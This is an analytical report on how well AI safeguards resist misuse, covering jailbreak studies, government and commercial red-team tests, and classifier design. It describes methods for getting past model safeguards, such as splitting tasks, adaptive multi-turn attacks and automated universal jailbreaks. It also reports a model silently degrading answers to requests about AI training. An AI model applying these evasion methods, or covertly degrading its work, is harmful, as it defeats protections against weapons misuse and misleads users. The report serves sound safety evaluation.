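The jailbreak tax, meaning the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken, has since fallen sharply for stronger models, as Zhu and colleagues showed by testing 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks. Performance fell more on tasks that depend on reasoning than on tasks that depend on recall, with average losses of 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's classifiers, but the strongest got past them on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology requests across three models, and it reduced Claude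 Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

For these figures, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer with each jailbreak and reported the one that scored best. An attacker without an answer key would not know which one to choose and might do worse. The benchmark questions were harmless, and the researchers assume that accuracy on harmful questions would fall by a similar amount.

In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic scored each answer by the number of relevant details it contained. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unsafeguarded model's. The comparison probably exaggerates how much detail is lost through jailbreaking,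 because red-teamers moved on once an answer reached the passing score.

### What novices can do with the help

The same report describes a small trial that measured uplift directly. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It divided them into three groups of eight, of which one had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak whenever they needed it. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

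The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. Its participants had got past the safeguards and received relevant answers, but the jailbreak had apparently made those answers too poor to help. With eight people per group, the experiment was too small to detect modest differences, and Anthropic warns against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks. Given the later findings on the jailbreak tax, a similar jailbreak might also do less damage to a newer model's answers.

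A larger study appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used several frontier models from mid-2025, others had only the internet, and ten alternated between the two. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Four of the tests also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models beat those scores on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

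The paper's abstract adds that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting hazardous information despite safeguards, but the underlying measure is weaker than that wording implies. Participants wrote notes after each task, and AI annotators searched the notes for signs of trouble with safeguards. The 89.6% are the participants whose notes contained no such sign, and none of the suggested topics for the notes mentioned safeguards. The annotations about safeguards may also be unreliable, because the annotators recorded at least one model refusal for 22.1% of participants in the internet-only condition, where models were forbidden.

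Participants may have had little trouble partly because developers allow many of the questions. Anthropic says one of the tests leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Participants could also turn to another model if one refused, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under stricter safeguards. The study is good evidence that novices could get useful help with difficult biology questions from the models of the time, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat safeguards on the most dangerous questions.

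Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models for eight weeks. Both groups had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that represent the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without them.

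So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through most tasks. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

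The results of Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measured different stages of a laboratory project. A novice who finds the right answer on a screen can still fail at handling equipment, keeping cells free of contamination or noticing that something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, errors that a novice would have trouble spotting.

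The models in the laboratory trial had no safety classifiers switched on, so safeguards cannot explain the weak effect there. Easy access to answers, which the 89.6% figure is supposed to show, therefore does not imply much more success in the laboratory. But both studies used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable. Neither study concerned cybersecurity, where much of the work happens on a computer and an AI agent can do it. Problems that a person can solve at a computer are a closer comparison for cybersecurity than laboratory work is.

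### Multiple-choice answers and AI judges

Nobody in these experiments completed an attack, so the researchers used substitute measures such as multiple-choice questions. These are easy to score and give a clear result, but they show the correct answer among the options. Recognising it is easier than producing it, and much easier than turning fifty such answers into a working plan. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses also treats an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, so an error they shared would count as correct.

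The filters also affect what the benchmark can measure. The researchers selected questions that strong models could answer and weak models could not, because those are where a strong model can provide uplift. The results show that such questions exist and that splitting them recovers many of the answers. Splitting might help much less with a typical harmful task, either because a weak model can already do it or because its parts are as recognisably harmful as the whole task.

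AI judges let researchers score longer answers, but they may reward an answer that is detailed but wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4 read the programs and estimated whether they would work. The researchers considered expert review of about 12,000 outputs too expensive, and argued that a jump from 3% to 43% was too large for the judge's errors to explain. That argument is reasonable for the largest gains, but less so for the smaller ones. Liao and colleagues found that some pairs of judges often disagreed, and their comparison left out cases without a clear majority. They say experts would have to review the answers before the scores could support claims about real harmful capability. When the answer is software, researchers can sometimes run it instead of using a judge, as Sun and colleagues did with small programming problems.

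Even with better scoring, these experiments would not measure how often people misuse models in this way. The researchers run the attacks themselves in every experiment, so a success rate of 50% means that half of their own attempts succeeded. Liao and colleagues state that their work does not establish how common such attacks are. Estimating that would require logs of real conversations, which are sensitive and which the researchers do not have.

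## Red-team tests by governments and outside evaluators

In the splitting experiments, researchers mostly sent prepared questions to a model and scored its answers. Red-teamers usually attack the whole system a customer would use, including its classifiers, and change their approach when something fails. Their results are therefore better evidence of how safeguards hold up against a determined person.

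To interpret a red-team result, a reader needs to know how much effort the testers spent, how many kinds of requests the bypass unblocked, and how useful the output was. A headline that testers "broke" a model may leave out all of this.

Testers usually report effort as hours of expert work, but how much they can do in an hour depends on the information they have. OpenAI gave the private companies testing GPT-6 Astra feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of its safeguards, and OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Anthropic shared its classifiers' scores with US and UK government testers and kept in daily contact with them at critical times. Ordinary users have none of these advantages, so they would probably need longer than the testers did, unless someone published a working method.

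OpenAI rates the severity of a jailbreak by checking first how much prohibited help it unblocks, and then how much of its ability the model keeps. For cybersecurity, it measures ability with ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A grader verifies how far each attempt gets, up to running the attacker's own code, so an answer cannot score well just by looking convincing.

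### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for the British government since November 2023. In February 2026, it introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This changes how we should read older figures for the expert effort a jailbreak takes, because computing time may matter more than skilled labour once a program can do the searching. AISI's specialists still had to build that program.

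AISI's newest cyber results, published on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), come from a test in which AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Both models found and exploited a way into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, although security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The result does not show whether a member of the public, who would face the safeguards, could get the same help, but it does show how much depends on them.

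AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the main source comparing safeguards across developers. It covers models released up to October 2025, so it includes none of today's leading models. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and they reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The bypasses were therefore broad, and the answers were informative, at least for people who could judge and use them.

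The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. AISI used requests for help with biological misuse to compare two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks then worked about equally well.

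Seven hours is less than a long working day for a specialist and would not stop a well-resourced group, but AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also argues that strong safeguards can delay misuse even if they eventually fail. As developing a model of any given ability becomes cheaper, more groups will be able to build one, and some will not safeguard it. If the first models to reach that ability are well defended, defenders have time to prepare before attackers get cheap and easy access.

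This 40-fold difference comes from one pair of models and from biology, which developers defend more heavily than most areas. AISI often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak.

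AISI gives two reasons for these gaps. Developers may build an extra classifier for only one kind of harm, which leaves weaker safeguards against the others. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block. Cybersecurity has many, so a figure for biology is a poor guide to how well a model resists cyber requests. The 10-minute figure is also a poor guide to current models, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since added classifiers for cyber misuse.

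Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent closed models, while others took specialists many hours to break. Davies said open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but AISI found that the least protected closed systems could be broken about as quickly as open-weight ones. Developers can still fix a weakness in a closed model after release, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

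AISI found only a very weak correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097). It used results from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and measured capability by each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into their defences. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the defences to match.

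More recent models do not clearly contradict this. GPT-6 Astra is more capable and more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also trained it with new methods for resisting jailbreaks. We would therefore expect it to be more robust if robustness depends on the work put into defences.

### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

AISI's testers are specialists, and companies cooperate with them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, instead tested public products covertly in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most used AI platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four produced usable attack plans, each in less than 12 hours.

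The plans were for physical attacks. Two platforms gave information for an explosives attack intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff overcame them with common bypass techniques. This confirmed, on products anyone can use, the critics' claim that users can still get help after a refusal.

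GAO also did more than most red-teamers to check the output. Its staff assessed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who helped decide which parts they could safely verify. They judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. This judgment is stronger evidence of usefulness than a grade from another AI model, but it doesn't measure uplift, which would require a comparison with ordinary searches.

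The tests also don't show which platform is safest. GAO randomly assigned each platform to either the explosives or the grid scenario and identified platforms by letter instead of name. It warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. One successful test per platform is also not enough to calculate a failure rate.

These results are only loosely relevant to cyber misuse. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's layered checks cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a plan to damage the grid with firearms would probably face weaker safeguards than a request for an exploit.

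### Fixed prompts and persistent users

Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, has published results specifically about cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test of six models. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 ways of getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. An AI judge recorded a violation if the response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

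An open-weight model had the most violations, on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that testing reveals large differences. But a few mistaken judgements are unlikely to explain gaps this large, and the gaps are consistent with AISI's finding that closed models vary widely.

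Scale also describes a more detailed way to score conversations. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, before they see the response, because a harmless answer can make a dangerous prompt look innocent. They then rate how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. For example, a user who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, but one who receives working code only has to choose where to use it. If several partial answers add up to a working tool, graders treat the model as having supplied the tool, which is how testers should score a harmful request split up within one conversation.

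Oathout and colleagues call the second rating "capability uplift", although it does not account for what the person could have obtained elsewhere. The 44% figure shows that an attacker refused by a closed model can often get an answer from an open-weight one, but not that the answer would be as good.

The 1,849-prompt test also does less than Scale itself recommends. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. A violation in the September test meant only that a judge found the text specific enough to act on. A low score can also mislead, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Scale therefore writes questions on the same topic at different levels of risk and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

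A violation rate below 1% still leaves room for up to 18 successful prompts out of 1,849, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a model gives way on 1% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 independent attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. A model may refuse a particular request however often someone repeats it, but a person who learns from each refusal may soon do better than 1%. A rate measured on fixed prompts can't be used to predict which will happen, because those prompts are not adapted to the model's earlier responses.

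*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims and had three AI judges vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that the choice of test can also change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) ranked models differently when it tested them with single messages than with longer conversations. The Next Web separately reported that Cisco had tested 15 models with questions about biological weapons. Success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, and the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats,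 said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

OpenAI has a stricter measure that gives an adaptive attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this measure, which OpenAI applied to the model without its classifiers.

OpenAI also reports an improvement on a fixed set of cyber jailbreak tests, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement because, as OpenAI explains in the system card, it built the tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training.

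*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that the security company 0DIN had found 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall suggests progress against known methods, but 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it could finish testing, so 11 is a minimum. The counts also don't show how much each jailbreak unblocks or how many new ones remain to be found.

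A model can also fail a fixed test when nobody tries to bypass its safeguards. In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the remaining 17.1% may reflect disagreement about which requests a model should refuse. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it did not count as refusals varied considerably in risk.

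### The search for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, several groups spent weeks trying to break its safeguards. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that requests on certain subjects go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. To use Fable 5's own cyber abilities, a tester therefore had to keep the request from being diverted and also get Fable 5 to answer it.

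Published accounts differ on how long this testing lasted. According to SecurityWeek, an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, lasted over 1,000 hours, in addition to internal and other external red-teaming. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* attributed over 1,000 hours to external red-teaming and mentioned the bounty separately. Anthropic later wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent "thousands of hours in total" on testing.

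Most likely, the 1,000 hours cover only the bounty and the larger total covers everyone, which would make the figures compatible. eWeek probably attached the number to the wrong activity. According to all three accounts, nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's total is too imprecise to use in a calculation, and it does not separate work on cyber requests from work on other subjects.

Thousands of hours of testing without success, compared with the seven hours AISI needed in 2025, suggest that safeguards have improved greatly, but the two figures are not directly comparable. AISI's figure is the time one expert effort took to succeed on biology requests, while Anthropic's is the combined time of many groups, some of which may have repeated one another's work. Anthropic's finding also doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks, such as the one Amazon researchers found in June.

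When testers find no universal jailbreak, they have shown that finding one is hard for people with their skills, tools and time. They have not shown that none exists. An invented example makes the difference clearer. Suppose that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one per 2,000 hours of work. The chance of finding none in T hours is then:

P(none found) = e^(−T/2,000)

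The chance that testers have found nothing is 61% after 1,000 hours and 8% after 5,000. If 500 people as effective as the testers each spent 40 hours on the released model, they would put in 20,000 hours in total and find ten bypasses on average.

By the same reasoning, if T hours of testing find nothing, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only discovery rates above about 3/T per hour. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible with about one discovery every 333 hours, and finding nothing in 3,000 hours with about one every 1,000. Further testing without a discovery lowers this limit, making a quick discovery less plausible, but can't reduce it to zero.

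Real searches may take more or less time than this model implies. Outsiders lack the testers' inside information, and the developer may suspend their accounts. Testers also tend to try the most promising ideas first, so later hours may yield less. But a new method, such as AISI's automated attack, can suddenly make each hour far more productive. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and it designed its defences to make one difficult to produce and to catch its use through monitoring.

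OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the outcome can depend on who is searching for jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added defences against them. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an AI processor, just to run the model under attack. However, the private teams may have tested a version that already had some of these defences, and the jailbreaks OpenAI found may not have met the same severity criteria.

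For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This wording leaves open whether testers found less severe ones.

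## How well filters and monitoring work, and what they cost legitimate users

A filter that blocked every question about biology would be very hard to jailbreak, but biologists could not use the model for their work. Red-team results therefore mean little without the share of legitimate requests that the same filter blocks. Developers set the balance between resisting jailbreaks and allowing legitimate requests when they build and tune their classifiers.

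### How a classifier reaches a decision

Anthropic developed its current filters from a design that Sharma and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with, and used it to generate training examples. They trained one classifier to judge users' requests and another to judge the model's answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

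The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* superseded that design in January 2026. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score as the model writes. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

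If the average crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A score of 0 means an estimated 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean that harm is more likely. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, or an estimated 66% probability of harm. Whether the system blocks the answer depends on the developer's final threshold.

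In their experiments, the researchers set thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They chose this refusal rate first, and it determined the share of attacks caught. A first-stage filter can flag far more exchanges because it only sends them for a closer look. During a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first-stage probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

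Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses a first stage that takes little compute and a second that takes more. OpenAI's first stage checks the topic of a conversation, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. This difference could matter when someone splits a task into separate questions. A topic filter should send even an innocent-looking question about exploits to the second stage, but it may miss a part of the task that looks like ordinary programming.

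### Measured results on weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
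|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that screening now takes less computing power. Anthropic estimates that the newest design adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to screen all traffic.

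The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. The last row is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, made over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 serious jailbreaks in roughly 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate. But the bounty did not show everything skilled attackers can do, since experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

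Anthropic announced that refusals had fallen by 87%, from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when the researchers measured their own version of the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of live requests, so the like-for-like fall was about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were refused, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

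An earlier public challenge better shows how these filters affect someone who proceeds one question at a time. Anthropic reports that 339 red-teamers got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The last question took each of them at least three hours, even after seven successes. All 339 would have looked equally successful if judged by one forbidden answer, although very few could have kept getting answers through a whole project.

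None of these figures concerns cybersecurity. Many cybersecurity requests are dual use, so a developer would probably have to block many more legitimate requests to catch the same share of attacks.

### What Fable 5's cyber filter blocks

Fable 5 uses the same two stages, a probe and then a classifier. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

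The classifiers sort requests into the four groups introduced earlier. Anthropic described its intentions for each group when it redeployed the model in July:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
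| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, analysing malware | Allow; a block is probably an error |

Anthropic blocks some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including ways to evade security software, because the techniques could do so much harm. Its cyber classifiers also do not cover some crimes, such as fraud without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities.

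Fable 5 blocks so many requests in the third group because its safety margin means a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also makes jailbreaking harder, because the filter still blocks a harmful request if a disguise makes it look only somewhat safer. But it also hinders people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the resulting blocks to frustrate users.

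Users whose requests are blocked usually still get an answer. At launch, flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user. Someone who splits a task may therefore get some pieces from a weaker model with its own safeguards. Anthropic said its early data showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. This figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. If a typical session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, a 5% rate per session would mean blocking about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the Sonnet 4.5 rate.

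### How the cyber filter held up

In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known browser flaws. On average, they flagged an attempt after 27 of a possible 300 turns. The delay suggests that the early steps of exploiting a program often look acceptable until enough of the work is done.

The most relevant test of splitting a task across requests used an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short cyber task. It could break the task into smaller pieces and rewind or restart the conversation after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their ordinary safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic both built the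 safeguards and ran the test, but the drop is large and contradicts the claim that a patient attacker can always complete a task by asking for its parts. The test is weaker evidence about pieces sent from unconnected accounts, where the limits that Sun and colleagues proved apply.

10a Labs, an outside tester, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. Anthropic's reviewers noticed something similar in the underlying model, Mythos 5. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an influence campaign one by one, the model refused the later parts because of what it had already supplied.

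Other testers had more success. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it had developed jailbreaks that sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because it was still adapting its methods to such tasks. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier method, then used Opus 4.8, under safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to find a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

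Such tests on Opus 4.8 also supplied most of the evidence behind the much-quoted 1,000 hours of bounty work. In the public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a similar probe. They found two jailbreaks that worked on one task each, but no universal jailbreak. They could not automate attacks through the API or rewind after a block, which a real attacker might be able to do. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

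### School biology and the August update

At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked legitimate questions most heavily in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question they blocked.

An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often Fable 5 blocks harmless questions. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

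It also blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security. With so few questions, a true block rate as high as 18% could produce that result about one time in 20. The questions also tested textbook knowledge, while a professional's request to examine real code is much closer to what the cyber classifiers are designed to detect. The test is therefore good evidence about the effect on biology lessons, but it provides little evidence about security work.

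Anthropic confirms in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its own assessments had suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic argued that a precise classifier would take weeks or months longer to build, and that a broad one let people use the model for other work in the meantime. It also noted that legitimate biology can require dangerous steps, such as growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

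In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The reduction was largest for questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous content, but gave no figure for how many more attacks it might miss.

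The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the original trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the realistic alternative to a model that hands 5% of requests to a weaker one was using the weaker model for everything, rather than a model that hands over only 1%. This is a good argument for people whose work rarely triggers the filters, but a biology teacher in June was already getting the weaker model for nearly everything.

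Legitimate users can plan for a filter's effects only if they know when it has acted. For requests about training frontier AI models, Anthropic at first lowered the quality of Fable 5's answers without telling the user. After strong objections, it apologised and switched to a visible fallback. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Telling users when a filter has acted also gives attackers feedback on every attempt.

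### The complaint from defenders

Security teams object that restrictions slow them down more than they slow attackers. A company's staff must follow a provider's rules, often during an emergency, while an intruder can use a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight model. In July, hosted models would not analyse an intruder's commands for the Hugging Face investigators. Anthropic's published categories treat incident response and malware analysis as benign, so a block of that kind would count as an error, but it would still leave defenders without the model's help during a break-in.

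How much a defender loses when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, give an indication. Mythos 5 reproduced known vulnerabilities from a description 83.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for Opus 4.8, so a defender doing this work loses little. Mythos 5 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits 88.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, so a professional testing whether a flaw is exploitable loses a great deal, as does an attacker who wants the same exploit.

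Anthropic accepts part of the complaint. It says it doesn't block all work on finding and disclosing flaws because it agrees with the long-held view in the security community that such work helps defenders more than attackers. It blocks automatic exploit writing because attackers can build exploits from published reports and patches. It describes the block on professional testing as temporary. With Fable 5.1, it allowed all users to search source code for flaws. Anthropic says that model's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. The filters improved despite a wider safety margin, which is possible if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

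To know whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, we would need to compare the time defenders lose with the time attackers lose, including attackers who switch to another model. Neither the complaint nor the reply includes that comparison, and one company's bad experience or a developer's count of blocked attacks can't replace it.

### Vetted access

Developers mainly accommodate professionals by checking who they are. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic directed people with legitimate dual-use cyber work to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, and reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners. It has since opened a similar programme for life scientists. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders similar access. GPT-6 Astra's exploit results are far higher under that programme, so what users can do with the model depends heavily on whether they are admitted.

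Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and propose repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it. The company limits what the model can be used for instead of vetting each user, which resembles the narrow permissions that Sun and colleagues recommend. Defenders get the model's help finding and repairing flaws without general access to its ability to attack.

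A user's statement to the model is a poor substitute for an identity check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Its staff examined each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies for the exemptions it offered in 2025. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch for access keys stolen from exempt organisations, because a thief with such a key would not need to split a task or find a jailbreak.

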